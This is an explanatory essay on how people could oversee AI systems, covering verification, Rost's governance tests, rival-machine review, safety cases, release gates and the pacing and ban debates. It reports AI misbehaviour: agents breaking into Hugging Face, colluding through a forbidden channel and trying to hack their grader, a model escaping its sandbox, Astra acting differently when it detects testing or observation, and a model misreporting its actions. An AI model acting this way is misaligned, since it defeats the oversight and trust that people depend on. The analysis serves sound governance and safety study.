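| Mathematical proof | Yes | No | Yes |
| Calculating a family benefit | Yes, the law | Partly, through complaints | Usually |
| Forecasting tomorrow's electricity demand | No | Yes, the next day | Yes |
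| Timing traffic lights | No | Yes, within weeks | Yes |
| National budget | Only for the arithmetic | No | Partly |
| Arms treaty | No | No | Rarely |

Mehta notes in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that researchers in France have used formal verification to catch bugs in software that calculates family benefits. Formal verification works here because the law specifies how to calculate the benefits, but the method could not establish whether the benefits are fair.

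Even in mathematics, a proof checker verifies only the statement it is given. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers written by an AI model, about 290 of them with code for the proof checker Lean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out that in around 38 of the 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said the code did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed so.

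A more public dispute concerned Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. OpenAI announced a proof that the theory is mathematically sound, and five outside physicists approved it in November by checking that the formal statement matched the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes them as saying "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written version. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the mathematician Peter Woit accepted that the code proved something, but objected that it was a weak kind of existence that the official problem explicitly excludes. The dispute was entirely about what had been proved, which people can still settle for themselves. Anyone who supervises a formally checked machine should therefore spend most of their time checking that the formal statement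 matches the intended problem.

Some mathematicians and philosophers think a certificate is not enough. Benjamin Friedman argues in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that believing a result because Lean accepts it is basically an appeal to authority. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof has to give people insight. An engineer who needs a theorem can usually do without the insight. Political decisions need an explanation as well as a check, because a pensioner who loses 2% of her income is entitled to know why.

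### Rost's six tests

Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. The philosophers John Rawls and Philip Pettit both relied on this assumption without mentioning it, because it had always held. Rawls wanted political power to rest on reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept, which requires that citizens can follow those reasons. Pettit wanted people to be able to contest whoever governs them, which requires that they can recognise when a decision is arbitrary.

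To see what happens without it, Rost imagines a superintelligent machine with limited public authority, such as checking whether states keep a treaty. Human institutions can override or dissolve the machine, and its mandate expires unless they renew it. He assumes the machine honestly tries to do its job. He then applies six tests to it, trying each first on an existing institution.

| Test | What it asks | Existing case | Result for the machine |
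|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can people assess the reasons for decisions that bind them? | Sentencing software | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | Can someone see what the authority does, make it explain itself and impose penalties? | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | Depends on technical progress |
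| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest its power, however kindly it uses that power? | European Commission | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it decide only what lower levels of government cannot? | National parliaments' checks on EU laws | Fails, but better design might help |
| Resilience | Can everything else carry on if it breaks down? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails, but better design might help |

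Rost thinks independent reviewers could restore subsidiarity by enforcing the limits of the mandate, much as courts do for public bodies. Using several machines that check one another could restore resilience, since relying on one creates a single point of failure. He sees no similar fix for legitimacy or non-domination. If the machine has power over people because it is more capable than they are, replacing an official or rewriting a mandate will not remove that power.

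Checks on an institution are usually independent of one another, so one can make up for another's failure. If a central bank explains its reasoning badly, for example, legislators can still question its governor and later appoint a different one. Rost argues that when a machine is far more capable than people, legitimacy, accountability and non-domination all weaken at once, because all three require someone who can judge the machine's work independently. If nobody can, a government's disclosure law, parliamentary committee and right of appeal could all become useless.

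One objection is that Rost took his tests from democratic theory, so a ruler whom citizens cannot understand was bound to fail them. He replies that the tests give varied results for existing institutions, which rigged tests would not. This only partly answers the objection, because people ran every institution he tested. His better reply is that the failures show what the theories depend on, whether or not one shares their values.

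Rost distinguishes opaque machine reasoning, which people lack the tools to see, from incomprehensible reasoning, which they could see in full and still not follow. How much of the argument holds depends on which problem people face. Better tools could fix opacity, and Rost concedes that his verdict on legitimacy changes if the problem turns out to be opacity.

Recent mathematics gives some hope here. Woit reports that within hours of the release of the Yang-Mills code, other groups were using AI agents to turn it into explanations that people could read. But readers then have to trust that the explanation matches the code. OpenAI published its solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, as a paper with Lean code. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the paper and the code do not correspond. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics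 does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, but not in the way the paper describes. A minister could likewise receive a sound budget with a clear and persuasive explanation that barely matched it.

### Laypeople who already supervise experts

Few voters could set an interest rate or land an airliner, yet the public supervises the people who do these jobs. If that supervision works, roughly equal mental ability between supervisors and those they supervise may matter less than Rost thinks.

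Jurors in a medical case cannot perform the operation in dispute, so they rely on surgeons testifying for each side, who can expose each other's mistakes. Courts do much worse when the expert has no rival. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a program that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime, although the court could not examine its method, which was a trade secret. The court required written warnings and forbade judges to let the score determine a sentence. Researchers later found that COMPAS predicted reoffending hardly better than untrained volunteers did, so a judge lost little by ignoring it. If a program were right far more often than any judge, it would be much harder to keep it advisory, because every judge who overruled it would have to explain why.

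Legislators can see whether central bankers hit their published inflation target. When the bankers miss it, economists who work for the legislature can say whether the cause was bad luck or bad judgment.

Aviation has the clearest outcomes. Few passengers understand wing loads, but everyone can recognise a crash, and investigators from outside the airline recover the flight recorders and publish their findings. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, and regulators around the world grounded the model within days of the second crash. Regulators could respond because the failure was obvious and the planes could be grounded, but by then 346 people had died. Certification had failed to catch the problem partly because the American regulator had let Boeing employees do much of the work.

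In each case, laypeople supervise experts by relying on other experts who are about as good. Rost's claim is therefore too strong if it means that each citizen must be as capable as each ruler. The public needs an equally capable expert on its side, and needs to be able to tell roughly when that expert has won the argument. For a superintelligent machine, that expert would have to be another machine.

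### Arrangements already in operation

In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) applied the same tests to existing arrangements. The table lists five of these arrangements, from the smallest gap between system and supervisor to the largest.

| Arrangement | Tests strained or failed, out of six | What gets in the supervisor's way | Would disclosure help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing software in American courts | 3 | Trade secrets | Yes |
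| American regulation of medical AI | 1 | More than 1,250 devices to watch | Partly |
| European Union's AI Act | 3 | Standards bodies turn words such as "fairness" into technical rules | Partly |
| UK AI Security Institute | 4 | Models may behave differently under test | No |
| AI companies' voluntary commitments | 6 | Companies write the rules and judge their own compliance | No |

Rost also looked at the International Atomic Energy Agency, which people often propose as a model for overseeing AI. Its inspectors count centrifuges and measure isotopes, so they need not be cleverer than the engineers they inspect. Tests can show that an AI model has an ability, but not that it lacks one. An AI agency would have nothing to count, even if it copied the nuclear agency's committees and treaties.

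The table is weak evidence that supervision gets harder as machines become more capable. Rost did all the ratings himself, and he points out that the most capable systems also happen to have the weakest institutions. Without the voluntary commitments, the numbers are 3, 1, 3 and 4. The ratings also describe early 2026, before Anthropic and OpenAI let in embedded evaluators. These evaluators have improved the information available but still cannot impose a penalty.

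More usefully, he compares the tests and finds that legitimacy and non-domination were under strain almost everywhere, while corrigibility and resilience varied with the quality of the institution. Medical regulators scored well on corrigibility because they have the legal power to recall a product and can use that power without understanding every device. Governments would do well to start with powers like this, which depend least on following the machine's reasoning.

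### Limiting the subject and the time

The simplest safeguard is to give a machine a narrow job for a short period. The US Food and Drug Administration uses a version of this for medical devices that change after approval. A manufacturer lists in advance the changes it may make, and any other change needs a new review. Similarly, a legislature could let a machine adjust bus fares by up to 5% each year and require a vote for anything larger.

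Rost describes how such limits tend to give way. Legislators see the machine doing well and hand it another subject, then another, each time by a proper vote. In a crisis it acts beyond its mandate, the action works, and everyone approves it afterwards. Boundaries between subjects are also vague. Bus fares affect traffic, which affects air quality and hospital admissions, so a machine could truthfully say it would set fares better if it also controlled parking.

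The European Union has tried to guard against this sort of spread in its own laws. The European Commission must reconsider a proposal if national parliaments with a third of the votes object within eight weeks that the matter should be left to the member states. Twelve parliaments did so in 2012 over a proposed law on the right to strike, and the Commission withdrew it. But the Commission said it had done so because the proposal lacked support among governments, and it could have kept the proposal despite the objections. A right to object is not enough to maintain a boundary, because someone must also have the power to enforce it.

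Time limits, like review dates, work best if the machine's mandate lapses automatically. But if nobody else can still do the job, as in the tax office whose experienced staff have retired, legislators will renew the mandate whatever they think of the machine.

### Judging by results

The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority is legitimate if people who follow its directions do better at what they already have reason to do. By this standard, a patient does not need to understand a doctor's reasoning if the doctor's patients recover. Rost considers this the most promising way for a machine to gain legitimacy.

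It needs a lot of results, though. If a machine has made $n$ decisions without a serious failure, a supervisor can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A machine that forecasts electricity demand every hour can build up a useful record in weeks. One that sets interest rates every month would need 300 decisions, or 25 years, to show that it fails less than 1% of the time. A machine that gave the right advice on its first ten treaties could still have a one-in-four failure rate. The formula also assumes that neither the machine nor the world has changed, but companies replace their models every few months, and strictly speaking, each new model's record starts from zero.

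Results are also hard to interpret when the machine affects everything around it. If unemployment falls after the machine sets a budget, nobody knows what would have happened under a different one. A capable machine could learn which figures its supervisors watch and improve those while making others worse. Supervisors would then need better figures, and possibly only the machine could check whether they were any good.

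Promotion by results also has a political drawback. In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) proposes that AI agents that review scientific papers should earn authority through the quality of their past reviews. He warns that this may reward agents for agreeing with those already in authority, who then keep their positions. To prevent this, he suggests a public record of decisions and an appeal to reviewers who had no part in them.

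Track records are therefore most useful for frequent, similar decisions whose failures are small, and least useful for the rare, large decisions where a government would most want help. A government could still use records on small decisions to choose which machine to consult on a large one, as long as it did not treat a good record as proof that the advice was right.

### Rival machines before a human judge

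If only a machine can check another machine's work, a government could ask one machine to write the budget and another to criticize it, with a person deciding between them. This helps because a flaw may be much easier to confirm than to find. The second machine might point out that the budget counts the same port revenue on page 9,000 and again on page 41,000, and a minister's assistant could look up both pages in ten minutes.

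Having machines criticize each other's work before a judge works less well when they disagree about something nobody can look up, such as how investors will react to a tax in eight years, because the judge may side with the more persuasive machine. A good rule would be to count a critic's objection only if it leads to something a person can check, though this would exclude some correct objections.

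Rival systems fail most seriously when they share the same faults. Suppose each of three reviewers misses 10% of serious errors. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same error 0.1% of the time. But they may come from the same company or have learned from the same data. Let $c$ be the share of errors that none of them can see, and $m$ the chance that a reviewer misses any other error. The chance that $k$ reviewers all miss an error is

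$$c + (1-c)\,m^{k}.$$

If half of each reviewer's misses come from the shared blind spot, $c$ is 5% and $m$ is about 5.3%. The three together then miss about 5% of serious errors, fifty times as many as three independent reviewers would. Adding a hundred more reviewers with the same blind spot would make almost no difference.

Törnberg therefore proposes choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different families of models, and recording which model wrote what. Each reviewer would submit its verdict before seeing the others'. Agreement among copies of one model should count for little more than one opinion. A government can check how often its reviewers make the same mistakes by planting known errors in documents and counting how many they all miss. Törnberg suggests similar experiments, in which researchers would give the same agents different rules and compare the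 results. He also runs a journal that applies several of his principles, but he presents them as ideas to test.

Even well-made, separate checkers can fail together. In July 2026, a false proof written with AI help passed both Lean's official kernel and a slightly outdated version of the main outside checker, because of two unrelated bugs. de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, argues that independent checking still works, since it took two distinct bugs to defeat it. Lean's maintainers had a fix an hour after the report. By November the community also had checkers formally proven unable to accept a wrong argument, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Budget reviewers will have bugs too, but nobody can prove that a reviewer never accepts a bad budget.

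A reviewer is also more independent when it is a different kind of machine from the one that did the work. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts Claude, which is fuzzy and statistical, with Lean's strictly literal checker. Two language models from rival companies are much more alike than Claude and Lean are.

Machines might also stop acting as rivals. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) describes market experiments in which AI agents pursuing their assigned goals divided up products or competed less, though nobody had told them to. Two machines that reviewed each other's budgets every year might gradually become lenient with each other. Pierucci and colleagues want public rules about who may act, what others can observe and the penalty for each breach, with a record of the evidence. Supervisors should also check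 that machines meant to work separately do so, because OpenAI's agents that broke into Hugging Face had coordinated through a channel they were not supposed to have.

### The power to revoke

Every other safeguard relies on a person or body that can take the machine's authority away. The Romans had an arrangement of this kind. In an emergency they could appoint a dictator with full power for at most six months to preserve the constitution, not to change it. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, ended a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned at once.

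Rost thinks this worked because the dictator was only somewhat more powerful than those around him, lived among people who expected him to step down, and would have suffered if he had refused. When such conditions weaken, emergency powers tend to last, as when Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC.

Törnberg would hold an identifiable person or organisation responsible for each agent, because a machine has no career to lose and an operator can copy or replace an agent that gets a bad reputation. A company that lost its licence and fee whenever its machine exceeded its mandate would have a reason to keep the machine within bounds. The company would also have a reason to hide any breach, so someone else would have to check for breaches.

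Revoking a machine's authority takes no special ability, but knowing when to revoke it might. If the people in charge cannot see the machine's failures, they will not act, and if the machine advises them on whether to act, the decision is partly its own. In either case their power to revoke its authority is only nominal, whether or not the machine would resist.

A legislature can keep a working alternative to its machine, just as a tax office can switch its agent off for a week each year. It could pay a small office of economists to prepare a plainer budget every year without the machine, and adopt that version every fifth year even if nothing seems wrong. This would cost money, and the plainer budget would probably be worse, but legislators would find it easier to stop using the machine. The law should also let them withdraw the machine's mandate without proving that it has made a mistake,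 since they may never be able to prove one.

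## Deciding when a system may be trained, used or released

By the time a legislature withdraws a machine's authority, the machine may have been at work for years. Its developer could have stopped earlier, before training it, before letting staff use it, or before releasing it to the public. Each of these decisions works as a control if one person has to produce evidence and another can refuse permission to proceed.

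### Three gates

Training has two main phases. In pretraining, a model learns from an enormous body of text and other data. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and a scoring system rewards the attempts that go well. OpenAI trains and tests its models in a sandbox, which is a sealed-off computing environment. Its employees then use a model for practical work, and after that the public gets it. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next. The company's gates look roughly like this:

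| | Start of training | Use by staff | Release to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The sandbox withstands attack, monitors cover the run, and smaller runs show aligned behaviour | The model does well on alignment tests, and monitors cover all use of tools | Tests by the company and outsiders show that safeguards against misuse work |
| Who decides | Executives, on the advice of a safety group | The same | The same |
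| Who can overrule | The board's safety committee oversees the decision | The same | The committee can delay a release, and the government has intervened informally |
| If the answer is no | The run waits while smaller ones continue | The model stays in the sandbox | OpenAI keeps the model back and may train it further |

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its main safety policy, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, and executives accept or reject the advice. These executives are among the people who lose most if a system is not approved. Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* reported that a board committee gained the power to delay releases when OpenAI made it independent of management.

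Governments have overruled companies too. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) note in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that both restrictions ended within weeks after informal negotiations. Companies can hardly prepare for such restrictions, because no law specifies what evidence would satisfy officials.

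The decision whether to train a system matters most, because training is the hardest step to undo. A company can take a faulty model off its website or stop its staff from using it, but METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that stopping a training run does not remove the risk that someone will steal the model. OpenAI's framework partly allows for this. It requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches its "High" threshold, and during development for one that reaches "Critical", even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

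Reviewers have the least evidence when they decide whether a model may be trained, because it does not exist yet. They have to reason from smaller training runs and older models, so a single company faces its own version of Collingridge's dilemma.

### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to older safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends it to building a system as well as deploying it. The burden is on the developer to explain why the system is safe enough, rather than on critics to prove that it is dangerous.

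Suppose a company wants its engineers to use a new coding agent and expects them to give it 100,000 tasks in the next year.

1. Claim. The chance that the agent sends company secrets outside the network during the year is below 1%. The claim names the system, the setting, the harm and the limit. "The agent is safe" would be impossible to check.

2. Argument. A leak requires two failures. The agent has to try to send something out, and the monitoring system has to miss the attempt. The company argues that both are rare.

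3. Evidence. The agent completed 3,000 test tasks without trying once, so the company is 95% confident that it tries in fewer than one task in 1,000. Security staff then staged 200 leaks. The monitor missed four of them, or 2%.

4. Doubts. The reviewers multiply the company's figures:

$$100{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \times 0.02 = 2$$

The evidence is therefore consistent with two leaks a year, far above the limit in the claim. The agent may never try to leak anything, but the company cannot establish that from 3,000 tests. To support the claim with the same monitor, it would need about 600,000 clean tests. The agent may also have recognized the tests, and it might hide a real leak better than the security staff hid theirs.

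The reviewers should refuse, even though each figure looked excellent by itself. The company could then disconnect the agent from the internet, so that a leak would require another failure, and submit a new case.

Real safety cases are much harder to write. In September 2026 OpenAI argued that developers should produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. But OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are difficult to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of ability.

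Some of the evidence is also becoming less reliable. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes safety tests on OpenAI's model Astra, which could tell about half the time that it was being tested. When testers told Astra that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. A reviewer therefore can't fully rely on either the test results or the written reasoning to predict how the model will behave in ordinary use.

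Anthropic plans to test its own methods on models that it has deliberately misaligned, much as someone might plant errors in a budget to see whether reviewers find them. A method that misses a planted fault is not good enough, but even a method that passes the test may still miss faults that nobody thought to plant.

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) makes the more basic objection that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. He argues that reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgments while under heavy pressure to approve, and companies would carry on as before with "a stamp of approval". The invented example partly supports him, because it works only for a harm that testers can define and count, and nobody could run 600,000 tests of whether a model would seize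 power if it had the chance.

Written cases have some value even if he is right. The reviewers in the example found the weak point by multiplying three numbers, which they could not have done if the company had only said it was satisfied.

### The second half of 2026

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that they attacked targets unrelated to their task, which nobody had asked them to attack. Some sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed, and the agents tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable group with similar faults could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

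OpenAI immediately suspended research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then decided case by case which could resume. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The largest planned run stayed on hold longer.

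For its most serious alarms, the company also required staff to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring needed extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models used to produce their output, so a less careful rival would have a sizeable cost advantage.

In September, an OpenAI research model found a gap in its sandbox and reached an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically, and staff were unsure whether it should have. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. That is five times the limit OpenAI had set in August for its most serious alarms.

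OpenAI then paused work on its most capable models. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this was the company's second pause in three months and that training resumed on 1 October with no internet connection.

In November OpenAI introduced a central off switch called Control Room. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every research job that uses agents needs an approved safety case and gets its own identification number. Each time the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the number is still authorized. The job can get no more output from 35 seconds after a stop order. If Control Room breaks down, it refuses all requests.

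This design is good because it works even if the job's own code does not respond to the order. But the 35 seconds start only after someone has decided to stop the job. In September the alarm worked, and most of the delay came from people who did not know what they were supposed to do. Monitoring models can now send the stop order themselves, which should help as long as they detect the problem.

Around the time of the September pause, OpenAI also cancelled the release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the reasons that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the Wall Street Journal. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools that might be unsafe. OpenAI hoped to put the same base model through more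 reinforcement learning and use it in later releases.

This shows that OpenAI's final check can block a release. But OpenAI gave up fairly little by refusing, because the previous version was less than a month old and still on sale. Sam Altman described the refusal as a normal decision about a product that users would not have liked.

The earlier release of Astra is more worrying. OpenAI held back a model that did visibly worse on its tests, but Rodriguez reports that it released Astra even though the testers had told the company they could not tell whether it was safe. In a safety case, such doubt should count against release.

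On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. The company will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that makes later models more capable. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* adds that no security incident caused the delay, that more than 100 employees moved from capabilities teams to alignment and security, and that the company had fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

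Outsiders cannot check most of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when pretraining starts. In a filing on 26 October, Anthropic had also told investors about a delay of more than a month, and it kept releasing new models that autumn. Still, companies tend to be careful in such filings, so the delay is probably real.

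### What a delay buys

The AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks the true figure is slightly higher, but far below six weeks.

The delay achieves so little because research continues. Anthropic's staff and existing models can keep looking for better training methods and use whatever they find when pretraining starts in January. The company loses only the extra speed the new model would have provided during the wait.

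A simple calculation, much cruder than the one behind Lifland's estimate, shows the size of the effect. Suppose the new model would make research $1 + s$ times as fast and arrives $w$ days late. By then the company is behind by $ws$ days of work at the old speed, which it makes up at the new speed:

$$\text{days lost} = \frac{ws}{1+s}$$

If the new model would speed up research by 6%, a delay of 42 days costs the company about 2.4 days.

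The 14-day wait is shorter but could matter more, because it applies to every new frontier model. It would matter most once AI did most of the research. If each new model then doubled the speed of research, each wait would delay progress by seven days. Lifland estimates that the rule would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians of wide ranges.

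Short pauses drew a similar objection in 2023, when thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* reported a debate in which nobody would defend that request. Most participants thought companies needed more than six months to prepare their next big model anyway. Chips would keep improving during the pause, so progress might come in one jump when it ended.

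A slowdown of a few days can still be worthwhile if the time is used well. If the security work stops a thief from copying Anthropic's next model, the six weeks will have been well spent. That is a reason to improve security, but the slowdown still gives society almost no extra time to prepare for what the model can do.

For a larger effect, the AI Futures Project would limit how much computing power companies may use for AI research. Its *How to pace the US frontier* recommends such rules over case-by-case risk assessment, because risk assessment is subjective and therefore easier for an incompetent or malicious government to misuse. Inspectors could also measure computing power, much as nuclear inspectors count centrifuges.

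### Signs that a gate has become a formality

- Testers get less time as models get stronger. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months before its release in 2023. In April 2025 some testers had less than a week with o3, according to a Financial Times report that Sostav's *OpenAI сократила сроки тестирования ИИ-моделей до нескольких дней* summarized.

- The standard depends on competitors. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If every company had such a clause, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them.

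- The rules are older than the abilities they cover. In August 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its original framework, mostly written in December 2023, was out of date for systems that can hack on their own, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reported.

- Reviewers have not fixed, before the tests, a trigger that would keep the gate shut.

- Forbidden work continues under a permitted name. Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts work on alignment and security, and Anthropic decides which projects qualify. A better way to train models may well serve both purposes.

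- Refusals never cost anything. Anthropic held back its model Mythos from February to June 2026, and Amodei thinks this probably cost it a significant part of its lead. A company that has never paid a price like that may be refusing only what it did not want to sell.

### The case for going ahead

All of this assumes that somebody should slow development down. President Trump rejected the idea in September, saying "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, sees safety as an engineering problem and expects the laboratories to solve it, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #188*.

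Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, warning that American regulators take years to approve new drugs and aircraft, and that China will win if AI has to wait for approval too. He also argues that only giant companies can afford the fixed costs of testing, so the rules would protect them from smaller competitors. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) gives the usual reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially when anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. That is a reason to test some small models, but the tests would still cost start-ups just as much.

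The best argument for speed is that delay also harms people. Amodei, who wants to slow down, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI can bring such cures forward, each month of delay means more deaths, though nobody can name the people who would have lived.

That argument works only if the developers stay in control of what they build. Huang's position is also conditional. Mowshowitz notes that Huang becomes strict about safety once he supposes the laboratories cannot solve the problem, because he is used to making chips, which have to work every time. A chip maker would not ship a processor if it could not tell whether it worked, and by that standard OpenAI should have withheld Astra.

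### The case for pacing

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, gives the basic reason for restraint, which is that developers need enough time for safety research at every stage. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then could barely act on their own and researchers would have had nothing useful to study. Today's models can deceive and hack, so researchers can study those faults directly. He believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

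The Hugging Face attack and the speed at which AI had begun to help build its successors changed his mind. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that Altman agreed the industry needed to pace frontier AI development. In July, more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies had signed a letter asking the government to support work on ways to slow automated AI research. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan are less certain that a slowdown will be necessary, but they favour cheap preparations now so that a government could impose one later.

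In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law based on five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or let staff use one, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers examine the models, and the government can block training, internal use or release.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
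4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
5. Regulators can stop a model that passes a set level of ability if its safeguards have not improved to match.

Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published their own proposal the same day. They want shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and they want companies to prove that their safeguards work before each new step. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond human understanding.

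Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company leading a race should not set its pace. He wrote this in September, when Anthropic was ahead and preparing to sell shares. He believes Amodei is sincere but points out that every part of the plan would benefit Anthropic. A slowdown that binds every company, for example, would leave Anthropic in the lead.

Like other critics of private evaluators, Karpf wants a government to back them, and he adds an argument about pay. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Karpf argues that evaluators who do similar work for a fifth of that will eventually apply for those jobs, and that evaluators whom the industry pays equally well will not be independent.

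Amodei has met part of this objection, since his November proposals would give the government power to block models and make embedded evaluators compulsory. His proposals could also be right even if they benefit him. Anthropic's lobbying is better evidence of its intentions. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI says that the company's lobbyists have promoted only one federal bill, which would have let the government block a model only when catastrophe was imminent. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes him calling for someone to write the bill that Amodei describes, and for Anthropic to then say publicly whether it supports it.

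Others think the five principles are too weak. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz cannot see how to write a risk assessment rule that a determined company could not evade. Westover compares safety cases to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, which is unwise for anyone who isn't sure the brakes work. Lifland would pause AI research in the United States immediately and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing.

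### The case for a ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who run a small research institute in Berkeley, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like present methods. Developers adjust billions of numbers until a model behaves well in training, but they do not write its goals, which may turn out to be quite different from what that behavior suggested once the model can act freely. A superintelligence with the wrong goals could take resources that people need to live, and people could neither stop it nor try again.

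The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter from October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Its signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

In September 2026, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar turned a similar idea into a bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations were in place. Sanders compares AI development to driving toward a cliff, and argues that the driver should brake because easing off the accelerator is not enough.

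A ban that covered only finished superintelligence would take effect too late, so the bill also outlaws systems with certain "precursor" traits. The magazine Reason objected in November that the bill would criminalize AI that already exists. Lawmakers could narrow the list of traits, but each one they removed would let development get closer to superintelligence.

Some critics reject the danger itself. Goertzel, who has worked on general AI for decades, calls the book's thesis "extremely incorrect" in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026). Amodei accepts that the danger is serious but thinks a pause is neither possible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build the machines first, the benefits are large, and he believes safe development is possible. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was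 not possible. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei never explains how he would find that out, or whether he would support a pause that included every country.

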